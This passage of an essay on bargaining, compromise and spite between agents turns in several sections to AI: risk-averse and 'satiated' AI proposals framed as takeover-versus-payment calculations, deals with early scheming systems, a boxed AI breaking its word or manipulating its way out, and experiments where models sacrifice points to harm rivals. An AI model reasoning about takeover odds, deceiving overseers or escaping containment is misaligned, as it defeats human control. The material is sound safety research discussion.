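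Some goals need only limited resources. Tomasik mentions egoists who want one immortal copy of themselves, or perhaps ten to be safe. Suppose such an agent needs 5 per cent of the available resources and has no use for the rest. If achieving its goal is worth 1, an even chance of winning everything is worth 0.50 to it, while a guaranteed 5 per cent is worth 1. A rival with constant returns gets 0.95 from the remaining 95 per cent, instead of 0.50 from the gamble. If both agents had goals this modest, they would have no reason to fight over resources.

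Finally, a single object might serve both goals. Tomasik supposes that someone designs a staple with room for paperclips inside. The staple maker has no reason to add the paperclips, but it can offer to do so in return for more steel. Suppose each unit of steel made into staples could also yield 0.2 units' worth of paperclips without using any more steel. If the staple maker gets 55 per cent of the steel, the paperclip maker gets 45 per cent directly and the equivalent of another 11 per cent inside the staples, for a total of 56 per cent. Both end up with more than the 50 per cent an even split would give them. A more inventive agent might find such a design where others had missed it, but only if the materials and the two goals allow one.

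### Tomasik's model of compromise

Tomasik's main example combines several of these gains. Two movements are racing to build the first AGI, and the winner will decide the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering dramatically, even if it means losing most wild habitats. Each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning and values winning at 100 and losing at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

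The welfarists could instead propose to remove 60 per cent of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. They would keep some animals of every kind to preserve diversity, and add robot animals and simulations that don't suffer. If the ecologists value this outcome at 60 per cent of a win, both sides get 60 for certain instead of 50 on average.

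The deal works because the ecologists care more about some animals than others, and because they might accept robots as a partial substitute. If they valued every insect as much as every elephant and wanted only living animals, they would do better to race than to accept a deal that removed 60 per cent of the animals.

Tomasik draws the possible compromises as a curve that bulges outward between the two outright victories. For illustration, he uses the formula

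*E* = 100 − *W*²/100,

where *E* is the ecologists' utility and *W* the welfarists'. When *W* is 60, *E* is 64, so on this curve the ecologists could do better than 60 at no cost to the welfarists. Under Nash's rule, which maximises the product of the two gains over 50, the welfarists would get about 61 and the ecologists about 63. Had the odds been uneven, the likelier winner would have demanded more before agreeing to anything.

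All the gains from compromise come from the bulge in the curve. If the curve were a straight line, the two sides would have nothing to gain, as with the machines that have constant returns. Tomasik acknowledges this for his own risk-neutral makers of paperclips and staples, when resources used for one can't also be used for the other.

The model also assumes that both sides agree on the odds and can rely on each other to honour a deal. Tomasik considers the second assumption a serious difficulty. Peaceful societies have contracts and courts, but no one could make a faction keep its promise once it had won control of the future. The model leaves out the damage that racing might do, and including it would make compromise more attractive. With three or more factions, some might leave a general compromise to make a better deal among themselves.

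Compromise is less common than its benefits might suggest. Tomasik imagines two equally matched bull seals fighting over a harem of 100 females. They could take 50 each and avoid injury. Evolution may have failed to produce this behaviour because estimating who would win is harder than fighting to find out, or because each seal gains by exaggerating its strength.

People pass up similar deals. In 2008 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that charities on opposite sides of debates such as gun control could take some of the money they spend opposing each other and give it to a cause both support. Tomasik had heard of couples who agree not to vote because their votes would cancel, but not of an organisation that arranged such deals for donations. He suggests that each side may be overconfident about how much its money achieves, or that people may donate partly to show which side they are on.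 A deal that advances the official cause may not satisfy donors who want to show their loyalty.

Some people also refuse to sell what they hold sacred, such as a holy site. Tomasik notes that offering them money can make them less willing to compromise, though they may give up one sacred value in return for another. A deal might still benefit them, but a negotiator who offers only money won't find it.

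### Whether trade eventually runs out

Some people expect cooperation to matter less in the far future, because agents will already have made every deal that benefits them all. Suppose several agents have divided the universe between them. Each uses its territory as well as it can for its own goal, and further scientific research would not help them do better. It may seem that they can then only compete for territory.

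The agents might still have reasons to trade. They may be good at different work, so they could specialise. A computer the size of ten galaxies might also be more efficient than one the size of a single galaxy, so agents who want computing power could gain by building one together. But these gains also run out once the agents have built the largest useful computer and given each job to whoever does it best.

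So agents could run out of new mutually beneficial deals and still have good reason to keep their old ones, which means they wouldn't necessarily be in pure conflict. The agents who traded planets for stars and got 0.80 each can't make another trade that benefits both, but both would lose if they went back to 0.50 each. Similarly, a shared computer keeps producing benefits for as long as its owners maintain it together.

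Cooperation is more secure when its benefits depend on both parties' continued work than when they come from a finished exchange. Once the paperclip maker has the planets, it no longer needs anything from the owner of the stars. If it could then seize the stars with little effort or risk, the earlier trade would give it no reason to hold back.

The agents might also make all their deals early and then spend billions of years carrying them out. Tomasik thinks the easiest time to divide space is before anyone sends probes. Afterwards, negotiation could be extremely slow. He imagines a congress for the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies about 110 million light-years across. Representatives sent from the edge as radio signals would take 55 million years to arrive, and the decisions would take just as long to travel back. That might still allow about 10,000 rounds of talks over a trillion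 years. Checking that distant galaxies kept their promises would be harder, because they might destroy the inspectors. So agents might stop making deals because they didn't trust each other, long before they ran out of possible gains.

### Risk-averse AI systems

If diminishing returns make agents more willing to compromise, developers might try to build AI systems that have them. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a report by Elliott Thornley and others from the research organisation Forethought, argues for this as a safeguard against *misaligned* systems, which have goals their developers didn't intend.

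They also use the example of a machine that wants paperclips. Suppose it has constant returns and thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe. People would have to offer it more than half the universe to make cooperation worthwhile for it. Giving it that much would leave people with less than half and could help the machine seize the rest. The machine also might not believe the offer.

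Thornley and his co-authors propose training systems to value their own wealth *w*, in dollars, roughly according to the formula

*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−0.01*w*).

With this function, $100 is worth 0.63, $400 is worth 0.98, and no amount is worth more than 1, so even the whole universe is worth hardly more than $400. Suppose the machine has a 50 per cent chance of a successful takeover, gets nothing if it fails, and thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that people will pay it for cooperating. The takeover is worth at most 0.50. A promised payment of *x* dollars is worth 0.51 × (1 − *e*^(−0.01*x*)), which passes 0.50 when *x* is about $394. If the machine discounts future money by 10 per cent a year, that sum is equivalent to about 10 cents a day.

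The result depends heavily on trust. If the machine thought it had a 90 per cent chance of getting paid, about $81 would be enough. At 49 per cent, no sum would be enough, because even an infinite payment would have an expected utility of only 0.49. Developers who make a machine risk-averse therefore have to convince it that they will pay, instead of having to find a large enough payment. Thornley and his co-authors expect small payments to help with this too, since developers can afford them and can build up a record of paying.

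The exact formula matters less. With a function 10,000 times less averse to risk, the necessary payment would be about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day, which, according to the report, is still worth paying for a superintelligent system's work. But a machine that is too risk-averse could steal $10 when it was almost sure of success, instead of cooperating for a less certain $394.

Thornley and his co-authors argue that a machine can consistently prefer a 51 per cent chance of $394 to a 50 per cent chance of the universe, and that nobody could therefore exploit it through a series of trades that left it worse off. If they are right, greater intelligence alone would give the machine no reason to change this preference, even though it may seem irrational.

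Alex Mallen makes a related proposal in *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. For example, an AI system might come to want high scores from the program that grades its work. Developers could give it those scores as long as they didn't catch it undermining their control. Mallen compares such a preference to hunger, which is harmless in people who can eat without stealing. A system that had only preferences like this would attempt a takeover only if it were more confident that the takeover would succeed than that it would keep getting what it wanted without one.

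One objection is that an AI system will probably want many things, and a single unlimited desire is enough to make it want more. *Can the AI be satisfied*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about the dangers of superintelligence, compares a person's need for oxygen, which is easy to satisfy, with the wish to make the world better, which isn't. Someone who has both will always want more, even with plenty of oxygen.

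But an agent that always wants more may still refuse to gamble for it. Suppose a machine gets 0.9 units of utility from having a need met that takes few resources, and up to 0.1 more in proportion to its share of the universe. If it attempts a takeover with a 50 per cent chance of success and loses everything when it fails, its expected utility is 0.50. Staying put gives it 0.90, so it would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were above 90 per cent. This holds only if developers stop meeting the machine's need after a failed attempt. If they went on meeting it, the same attempt would have an expected utility of 0.95, and the machine would try.

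Mallen also warns that if the machine's other motives are ambitious and misaligned, satisfying its modest wants may leave it free to concentrate on the ambitious ones. Finding out what a system wants is also hard. When he tried his procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, it generally denied having preferences of its own. In one of two trials it reluctantly chose between the options, which involved a $50 donation to charity, and in the other it rejected both. We can't tell from these answers whether the model had preferences it didn't reveal.

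Neither proposal would restrain a system that was nearly certain it could take over. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* therefore focuses on misaligned systems that are still too weak to have a good chance of taking over, but could help people stop more dangerous ones later. A risk-averse system might also wait until its chances improved, or be too cautious to risk revealing itself in a deal.

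Developers would also have to give agents the right preferences. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) expresses the desired traits as first-person statements. In one, the agent states that money and computing power have "steeply diminishing marginal utility for me", and in another that it is content with enough. A further trait limits this caution to the agent's own resources, so it will still take risks with a user's money if the user wants.

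Developers can afford to offer only small gambles in training, while a takeover would be an enormous one. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to avoid risk when the stakes were low, then tested whether it also avoided risk when the stakes were astronomically high. *Risk-Averse AIs* describes the generalization in such experiments as substantial but imperfect. This is some evidence that training can change how a model chooses between gambles far larger than those it has seen. The evidence is weaker for a more capable system with a real opportunity to seize power. Such a system might also have learned to give risk-averse answers while its developers were testing it.

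## Agents that want others to lose

The machines that compete for steel harm each other only because both need it. Other agents have *spite*, a preference for another party's loss for its own sake. Spite can prevent cooperation even when there is plenty for everyone.

### A simple model of spite

Suppose Rosa and Tom, the two farmers, now care about each other's harvests as well as their own. Each farmer's utility is

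*u* = *m* − *s*·*n*,

where *m* is the farmer's own harvest, *n* is the neighbour's, and *s* measures spite. A farmer with *s* = 0 cares only about their own harvest. A farmer with *s* = 0.5 would give up anything less than half a unit to destroy one unit of the neighbour's.

Without a deal, each farmer harvests 1. A joint irrigation project would raise each harvest to 3. Each farmer would gain 2 from their own larger harvest and lose 2*s* from their neighbour's, so their utility would change by 2(1 − *s*).

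| Spite (*s*) | Utility without the project | Utility with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | +1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |

At *s* = 1, each farmer's utility is their own harvest minus the other's, so Tom loses whatever utility Rosa gains. Their preferences are strictly opposed, and no project, however large, could benefit them both.

When *s* is above 1, both farmers can gain by agreeing to destroy their harvests. If *s* is 1.5 and they burn both fields, the harvests fall from (1, 1) to (0, 0) and each farmer's utility rises from −0.5 to 0.

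Milder spite can block a project that benefits one farmer more than the other. Suppose the project gives Rosa a harvest of 5 units and Tom a harvest of 3. Rosa's utility changes by 4 − 2*s* and Tom's by 2 − 4*s*, so Tom refuses once *s* exceeds 0.5, even though his harvest would triple. But if Rosa gives Tom one of her units, both end up with 4, and each farmer's utility changes by 3(1 − *s*). When *s* is 0.8, the project lowers Tom's utility by 1.2 without this transfer and raises it by 0.6 with it. Transfers can therefore restore agreement up to *s* = 1.

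A spiteful agent may also be able to cooperate with a more tolerant partner. Suppose Tom has *s* = 2 and Rosa has *s* = 0. Tom will accept a project if his harvest rises by more than twice as much as hers. If there are 4 extra units to share, he could take 3 and leave her 1, which would raise his utility by 3 − 2 × 1 = 1 and hers by 1. When they can divide the extra harvest freely, both can gain as long as the product of their *s* values is less than 1.

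### Motives that resemble spite

An indifferent agent may harm others by neglecting them. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes a setting in which AI agents could send each other useful information without giving anything up, and some withheld it. Either spite or indifference could explain this. Indifference becomes a less likely explanation if an agent gives up something it wants in order to harm others.

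Envy means minding that someone else has more. An envious Tom may reject (5, 3), but he doesn't object to (3, 3), and once he is ahead he doesn't want to harm Rosa. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) estimated how much people's choices reflected envy and guilt about having more than someone else. The average weight was about 0.02 for envy and 0.26 for guilt, though individuals varied widely. Other participants who had to predict these choices at first expected an envy weight of about 0.20 and almost no guilt. Some people might therefore avoid a deal because they wrongly expect the other side to resent their gains.

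An agent may also want to rank first. If Rosa cares only about rank and already has the larger harvest, she gains nothing by burning Tom's field, whereas she would gain if she were spiteful. Economists use the term *positional goods* for things that people value by comparison with what others have, such as the tallest house on a street. If every house gains a floor, the same house is still the tallest. In a contest with ten places, anyone who moves up pushes someone else down, so no agreement can improve everyone's rank.

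Rivals for rank may still both gain from cooperating. Two runners who both take a dangerous drug may finish in the same order as if neither had taken it. If they also care about their health, both benefit from a test that stops them both. Rivals might also care most about different contests. If one mainly wants to be the best sprinter and the other the best chess player, each could help the other win.

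Someone who punishes a cheat may not be spiteful either. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), people could pay one token to destroy five tokens of someone else's bonus, and nobody gained money from this. In the model above, anyone with *s* greater than 0.2 would pay. But the researchers designed the game so that the main reason to pay was believing that the target didn't deserve the bonus because they had looked up an answer from an AI system.

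*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) gave AI models a chance to punish a partner. After giving the partner 50 points and getting nothing back, a model could give up 6 points to reduce the partner's total by 30. A model that does this might be spiteful, or it might be punishing the partner for failing to cooperate. A researcher could tell which by giving the model the same choice with a partner who had done nothing wrong.

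### The anti-agent

As *s* grows, an agent cares less about its own harvest relative to its neighbour's. In the limit, nothing it could receive would make up for any gain to the neighbour. Armstrong's anti-agent, whose only goal is to frustrate another agent, is this limiting case.

Armstrong used the anti-agent to illustrate how wide a range of goals people could build into a machine. An anti-agent's target needn't still exist. For example, it might ruin a dead enemy's country because the enemy would have hated that.

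A living target has no deal to make with the anti-agent and has reason to hide what it wants. Bill and Jack, the boys who traded a pen and a ball, gained because each knew what the other valued. An anti-agent would use such knowledge to choose what to destroy. If both became more intelligent, the target might get better at hiding its goals and the anti-agent better at discovering them.

The anti-agent could still cooperate with everyone except its target. It might trade with a steel producer to get weapons, or work closely with a second anti-agent that had the same target.

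### Preferences that make conflict cheap

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, asked why very capable AI systems might fight. They call a conflict costly if every party would prefer the same alternative outcome, and explain such conflicts by problems with information, commitment and coordination. But an agent might not find conflict costly. A purely spiteful agent acts as if it wanted to minimise another agent's utility, so there may be no outcome that both prefer to fighting.

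Their other example is an *unforgiving* agent, which would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept any settlement except its favourite. If two such agents have different favourites, neither will ever give way.

Advanced AI systems might be much better than people at proving what they want and making binding promises. For example, they could let each other inspect copies of themselves. These abilities could help two agents that want peace but don't trust each other. But if one agent prefers war to every settlement the other would accept, an inspection would only show them that no deal is possible.

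Clifton and colleagues consider these extreme cases "prima facie quite unlikely" and place them at the end of a spectrum of *conflict-prone preferences*, which also includes a liking for risk. A mildly spiteful agent may still prefer peace, but it will accept fewer settlements because the harm war does to its opponent partly makes up for its own losses.

The two machines that could share steel or fight for it illustrate this. Suppose each has an even chance of winning, a fight destroys 20 per cent of the steel, and each machine's utility is its own steel minus *s* times the other's. Without spite (*s* = 0), both prefer any division between 40–60 and 60–40 to fighting. With *s* = 0.5, the range shrinks to between roughly 47–53 and 53–47, and at *s* = 1 there is no division that both prefer to fighting.

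When the range is narrow, a small mistake can start a war. Suppose each machine wrongly thinks it has a 55 per cent chance of winning. Without spite, each expects 0.44 from a fight and still prefers half the steel. With *s* = 0.5, each values the fight at 0.44 − 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.26 and an even split at 0.25, so they fight. If the machines could prove their true strength to each other, they would share the steel instead. Such proof therefore helps mildly spiteful agents, but not those with *s* at 1 or above.

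### When spite evolves

Spite is hard for evolution to explain, because it harms the agent that acts on it as well as the victim. Biologists define a behaviour as spiteful if it lowers both parties' lifetime reproductive success. The biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed in 1970 that natural selection could sometimes favour such behaviour. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, set out the condition, known as Hamilton's rule:

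−*C* + *RB* > 0.

*C* is the cost to the actor, *B* is the effect on the victim, and *R* is how closely the two are related. Since *C* is positive and *B* is negative, the rule can hold only if *R* is also negative. A negative *R* means the victim is less genetically similar to the actor than the bystanders who benefit when the victim stops competing with them.

Suppose the actor has a 0.1 probability of sharing a particular gene with the victim and a 0.4 probability of sharing it with a bystander. Patel and colleagues' formula gives

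*R* = (0.1 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = −0.5.

If the attack reduces the victim's surviving offspring by 5, then *RB* is 2.5, and selection favours the attack as long as it reduces the actor's own surviving offspring by less than 2.5. But the actor has to direct the harm at less similar individuals. If it attacks at random, victims and bystanders are equally similar to it on average, so *R* is zero and selection can't favour the attack in this way.

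Hamilton thought that indiscriminate spite could also evolve in small populations. In a population of *N* animals, each animal's relatedness to the others is −1/(*N* − 1) when measured relative to the whole population, including itself. In a population of 11, this is −0.1.

Patel and colleagues argue that this calculation mislabels selfish behaviour as spite. An animal that harms a rival frees up food or space, and in a small population its own offspring get a larger share of it. For example, male fig wasps fight over the females inside a fig, and they fight much more fiercely when there are fewer males. If they attack rivals regardless of kinship, selfishness explains the fighting better than spite does.

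In some models, spite can also evolve under other conditions. In *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite*, individuals accept a loss to damage the environment for whoever comes later, and this behaviour can evolve even in local populations of 50. Fulker, Forber and colleagues (2021), in *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*, showed that individuals can also come to harm others at a loss to themselves when their behaviour and choice of partners evolve together. In *Prejudice driven spite* (2025), spite spreads in small simulated populations once prejudice is strong enough. These models widen the range of conditions in which spite is possible, but they don't show how often those conditions occur in nature.

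*Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* reports that spite in the evolutionary sense is extraordinarily rare, although spiteful actions are surprisingly common among people. Both claims can be true because a wish to harm others can benefit the person who has it. Suppose a man hates his rival and would accept a loss to see him fail. If men with such feelings have tended to drive away competitors and raise more children, evolution has favoured the hatred. The man still wants his rival to fail for its own sake, so he is spiteful in the sense that matters for bargaining.

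How common this is depends on the target. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton note in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* that people rarely want to impose large costs on others in general. But the desire to punish perceived wrongdoers is ubiquitous, and hostility towards other groups is widespread and has contributed to genocides. Someone might therefore have an *s* near zero towards most people and above 1 towards one enemy. Spite strong enough to prevent all cooperation is probably rare between strangers but much more common between parties with a history of conflict.

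### How training might produce spite

AI training also selects some behaviours over others, and Macé and colleagues suggest several ways in which it could favour spite. For example, developers might reward systems for beating their rivals. Suppose two systems would score 10 each if they cooperated, but if one sabotaged the other, the saboteur would score 8 and its rival 4. A developer who rewards high scores would favour cooperation, while one who keeps only the winner would favour sabotage. A system trained to win might come to want its rivals to fail even after the contest. As with the wasps, the pressure towards spite should be greatest in contests with few competitors, where hurting one rival helps most.

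Spite can also improve a system's bargaining position. If others know that it hardly minds a fight that harms both sides, they may give in to its demands. In the earlier example, Tom got 3 of the 4 extra units because he would have refused a smaller share.

An AI system that imitates people might copy someone who retaliates for no benefit. People in negotiations also often overestimate how much their interests conflict, and the system could mistake this error for spite.

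One recent result suggests that language models may not be prone to seeing malice everywhere. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, compared how people and the model Gemma 4 12B explained an employee's response to misconduct by colleagues. Depending on what the employee did, people mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues in about 8 to 16 per cent of their answers, and the model in at most 1 per cent. When the story gave the employee a grudge, the model mentioned such a motive in 55 to 93 per cent of its answers. But the study tested how a model interprets other people's motives in one kind of situation, and a model that rarely sees malice might still behave maliciously.

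Spite might also arise because training never corrects an excessive punishment. Suppose several systems learn to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. If none ever betrays another, they never carry out the punishment, so training doesn't make it milder.

Macé and colleagues propose rewarding absolute performance, replacing zero-sum games with other tasks that teach the same skills, and filtering out spiteful examples. They aren't confident these measures would work on a system whose goals had already gone wrong, because nobody can yet reliably predict how habits learned early in training will affect its final goals.

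### Tests of AI systems

*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) describes a standard test in which someone makes six choices about how to divide money or points with another person. Researchers average the amounts the chooser keeps and gives, subtract 50 from each average, and convert the ratio of giving to keeping into an angle. A person who keeps 90 and gives 40 on average has an angle of about −14 degrees, which counts as competitive because it is below the cutoff of about −12 degrees.

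*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, reports that language models mostly score as prosocial on such tests. It also warns that models tend to give socially desirable answers when they describe themselves.

In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) gave eight language models choices that could lose them points. The table shows one set of options and the level of spite at which each would be best in the model of *s* above.

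| Option | Model's points | Rival's points | Best choice if *s* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | below 0.17 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0.17 to 0.67 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 0.67 to 0.75 |
| D | −1 | −6 | above 0.75 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 consistently chose B. They may have been spiteful, but an envious model, or one that wanted to rank first, would also reject A because it leaves the rival ahead. Llama 4 Maverick moved towards options that heavily penalised the rival, even when this left it worse off too. In another version of the game, Qwen3-30B gave up four points to lower its rival's score, but only after seeing the rival make an aggressive choice, so it may have been retaliating.

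The prompts presented the game as a competitive evaluation and told each model whether it was ahead or behind, so a model might have sacrificed points because it took winning to be its task. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) also found that competitive pressure made debates between AI agents less effective and less reliable, and concluded that the design of the environment matters as well as the model. These experiments show that some models will give up points to harm a rival in a contest, but they are weak evidence that a model wants a rival's loss for its own sake. Newer systems may behave differently.

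### Punishment that sustains cooperation

A willingness to harm others can also help people cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma about water, Tom gets 3 by overpumping while Rosa holds back, and 2 if both hold back. Suppose Rosa can afterwards give up 0.3 to take 1.5 from him. If she will never deal with him again and cares only about her own water, she has no reason to do this, and Tom can overpump without being punished. But if she wants cheats to suffer and he knows it, he expects only 1.5 from overpumping, so he holds back. If both farmers are like this, each does better by holding back as long as the other does, and neither has to punish the other.

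The threat works because Tom can avoid the harm by behaving well. If Rosa would harm him whatever he did, he would have no reason to behave well.

Even conditional punishment can start a feud. If Rosa mistakes a dry month for cheating and punishes Tom, he may retaliate. Macé and colleagues cite a review suggesting that people don't consciously think about deterrence when they take revenge, and may take it in ways that make no sense as deterrence. They want AI systems that can punish uncooperative behaviour without wanting to harm anyone for its own sake.

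A less spiteful system might get worse deals, because its rivals would have less to fear from it. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, since rivals may not know how spiteful a system is or may have already committed to a strategy. They think reducing spite is moderately more likely to do good than harm.

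## When one party is much stronger

Cooperation can fail even when a machine wishes nobody harm, because it may have little use for a much weaker partner. Waser expected people and a powerful AI to keep benefiting each other indefinitely, but his critics in the 2010 thread asked what people could offer the AI.

### Comparative advantage

In standard economics, two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose an AI can make 100 units of good A or 100 units of good B in an hour, and a person can make 1 unit of A or 2 units of B. For each unit of B it makes, the AI gives up one unit of A, while the person gives up only half a unit. She therefore has a *comparative advantage* in B, meaning she gives up less of the other good to make it.

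Suppose she spends an hour making 2 B and trades them to the AI for 1.5 A. She could have made 1 A in that hour, so she gains 0.5 A. The AI would have had to give up 2 A to make the 2 B itself, so it also gains 0.5 A. They would both benefit if the AI gave her any amount between 1 A and 2 A.

The gain comes from the difference between their ratios. If the AI learned to make 200 B an hour, it would give up half a unit of A for each unit of B, just as she does, and neither would gain from trading. If it learned to make 400, she would have a comparative advantage in A instead. She could spend an hour making 1 A and trade it for 3 B, when she could have made only 2 B herself in that time. The AI would give up 4 B to make that unit of A itself, so each gains 1 B. Greater skill can therefore end one trade and make another worthwhile, and as one commenter in the thread pointed out, clever people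 shift comparative advantages all the time by improving their methods.

A gain from trade may still be too small to live on. In the original example, the person can't earn more than 2 A an hour by making B, because at any higher price the AI would make its own. If her food and land cost 3 A an hour, perhaps because machines are bidding for the same land, trade makes her better off, but she still can't support herself.

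### What removes the gain

The replies to Waser raised two objections to relying on comparative advantage. One was that trading has costs. At a price of 1.5 A, the AI will refuse if finding the person, explaining the job and checking the work cost it more than 0.5 A. If she lowered her price to just over 1 A, the AI could bear costs of almost 1 A. If the costs were 1 A or more, no price would benefit them both.

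When a fast machine trades with slow people, much of what it loses may be the work it could have done while waiting for them. The AI makes a unit of A every 36 seconds, so its gain of 0.5 A is worth 18 seconds of its work. If dealing with the person takes 5 seconds, the AI forgoes about 0.14 A, and the trade is still worthwhile. If the AI becomes 1,000 times faster at both tasks, the ratios don't change and the trade still offers it 0.5 A, but in those 5 seconds it could make about 139 A. The AI is then better off not trading, even though the person still has a comparative advantage.

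The other objection was that comparative advantage only shows that trading with someone is better than ignoring them. A powerful agent may also be able to take what the person has and use it for something else. Suppose the AI could use the land and energy she takes up to run equipment that makes 10 A an hour, and that seizing them would use up the equivalent of 1 A an hour. It would then gain 9 A an hour by seizing them and only 0.5 A by trading. One participant said that even his complete submission would be worth less to such an AI than one of his organs. People rarely have this option with one another, because they can't turn a neighbour into a better worker.

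Waser asked in reply how useful people might be if the AI treated them well, and what it would cost to build something better that wouldn't rebel. A critic answered that an AI that wanted paperclips would judge people by how many they made, and that specialised machines would make more. Who is right depends on what such machines would cost to build and run, and neither had figures for that.

Being able to seize something also lowers what the stronger party will pay for it. Suppose a person owns land that would be worth 100 A to an AI, and seizing it by force would destroy 30 A of that value. The AI does better to buy the land at any price below 30 A than to seize it, so a sale can leave both better off than a seizure would. If the AI had to respect her ownership, it would be willing to pay almost 100 A. If it could seize the land without damaging it, it would pay nothing. Nash's first theory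 of bargaining left out such seizures.

### Cooperation with those who have nothing to offer

Some people have hoped that a better theory of rational choice would lead a powerful AI to be generous. According to some of these theories, an agent should cooperate even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma if the other player's choice depends on how the agent decides. Nate Soares, who works on the risks of advanced AI, argued in 2022 that people who take comfort from this misunderstand the theories. An agent that follows them cooperates because it expects cooperation to get it more of what it wants. An AI that wants paperclips will help people only if it expects to end up with more paperclips by doing so.

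Soares illustrates this with a rock that has the word "cooperate" written on it. If the rock replaced Tom in the water-pumping game and always "held back", Rosa's choice would have no effect on it, so she would overpump to get 3 instead of 2. Soares thinks people would be in the rock's position if they released a powerful AI without being able to tell how it would treat them.

Suppose someone has such an AI locked in a box and offers to release it in return for half the universe. The deal seems to benefit both of them, because the AI gets nothing if it stays in the box. But the person can't tell whether the AI intends to keep its word. She guesses that there is a 50 per cent chance it will, decides that a quarter of the universe on average is a good return, and lets it out. She would have released the AI whatever it intended, so it gains by breaking its word, because it then has the whole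 universe for paperclips instead of half.

Keeping its side of the bargain would be worthwhile for the AI only if the person could tell which AIs would do so and released only those. A dishonest AI would have even more reason than an honest one to appear honest. Soares suspects that anyone who understood an AI well enough to tell the difference could build one that helped people without a bargain. He also expects that the AI would manipulate its way out of the box long before the negotiations reached that point.

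Even if people asked for a single star instead of half the universe, Soares argues, the AI could turn that star into paperclips too. He allows that a star would be easier to get from an agent with diminishing returns, to which one more star is worth little. Diminishing returns helped equally matched agents share, and they also reduce how much a strong agent loses by being kind to a weak one. But if the star is worth anything to the agent, the agent still needs a reason to give it up.

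Soares's argument concerns an agent that wants only paperclips. An AI that also cared a little about people might leave them a star for their own sake. Soares treats this as a separate hope, and thinks giving an AI real compassion is about as hard as the whole problem of getting it to want what its makers intend.

### Hume, Gauthier and Carlsmith

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among people but too weak in body and mind to retaliate when mistreated. He thought humanity would require people to treat them gently, but people would owe them no justice. The creatures could have no property, because they would keep their possessions only as long as their masters allowed it. Hume thought people already stood in this relation to animals. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over the native peoples of the Americas had tempted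 them to imagine the same relation there, and to throw off the restraints of both justice and humanity.

The gentle treatment depends on the stronger party having some sympathy. Hume was writing about people, who often have it. An agent without sympathy would have neither of Hume's reasons to hold back.

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality from self-interest in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His rational agents are *constrained maximisers*, who keep to a joint plan with others disposed to do the same, even when they could gain by cheating. They accept this constraint because others can often recognise a cheat and will refuse to deal with one. In his view, moral rules are roughly those that such agents would agree on if they bargained with full knowledge of their own strengths.

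Gauthier also limits what people may do before they bargain. They may not make others worse off than those others would have been without any contact, except to avoid becoming worse off themselves. Pushing someone into a pond breaks this rule, but leaving a stranger to drown there doesn't, because the stranger would have drowned anyway. The rule only applies between people who intend to cooperate.

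The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects that this makes the consideration a person receives depend too much on their power. He imagines two men, Big and Little. Each can create one happy day for himself or two for the other, so if they cooperate, each gets two. But Big can also get three happy days by burning Little alive. If Big cares only about himself, he does better by burning Little than by cooperating. If Little could offer only 1.1 happy days, Big would burn him for 1.2. If Little had nothing to offer, Big would burn him for any gain. Carlsmith points out that people with severe disabilities, future generations and animals may be in Little's position.

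Gauthier's bargainers know who they are, and Big never made a pact to spare Little. He might have made one if neither had known which of them he would be, but Carlsmith argues that the mere fact that someone would have made a promise gives them no reason to keep it. For example, most people would agree to tear out some of their hair on hearing a certain word if an eccentric paid them ten million dollars. Nobody has made them this offer, so they have no reason to tear out their hair when they hear the word.

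Carlsmith objects that Gauthier's rules are not the morality we wanted, but this objection doesn't show that strong, selfish agents would behave any better than Big. He warns that trying to derive ordinary morality from self-interest may lead people to expect AI systems to become kind once they are clever enough. He still thinks Gauthier explains much of everyday life, in which people return favours and protect their reputations, and doubts only that this would protect the weak from the strong.

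### Fear of someone stronger

An AI far stronger than people might meet something far stronger than itself. *Cooperation is optimal, with weaker agents too* (2024), a post on LessWrong, uses this possibility to argue that even a very powerful agent should treat the weak well. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, so AIs from other civilisations may have had a long head start. Those AIs would also worry about meeting something stronger, so all of them could follow the rule of treating weaker agents as they would want stronger ones to treat them. The post relies on a form of *superrationality*, the idea that agents who reason alike can act on an agreement they never discussed.

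Following the rule might take few resources. The post suggests that an AI could let people live on a protected "island" while it used almost everything else. Suppose the island takes up a share *c* of the AI's resources, and the AI has a probability *p* of meeting a stronger agent that spares those who spared the weak and destroys the rest. An AI with constant returns expects to keep 1 − *c* of its resources if it spares people and 1 − *p* if it doesn't, so it should spare them if *p* is greater than *c*. If *c* were one ten-thousandth, a probability of just over 1 in 10,000 would be enough.

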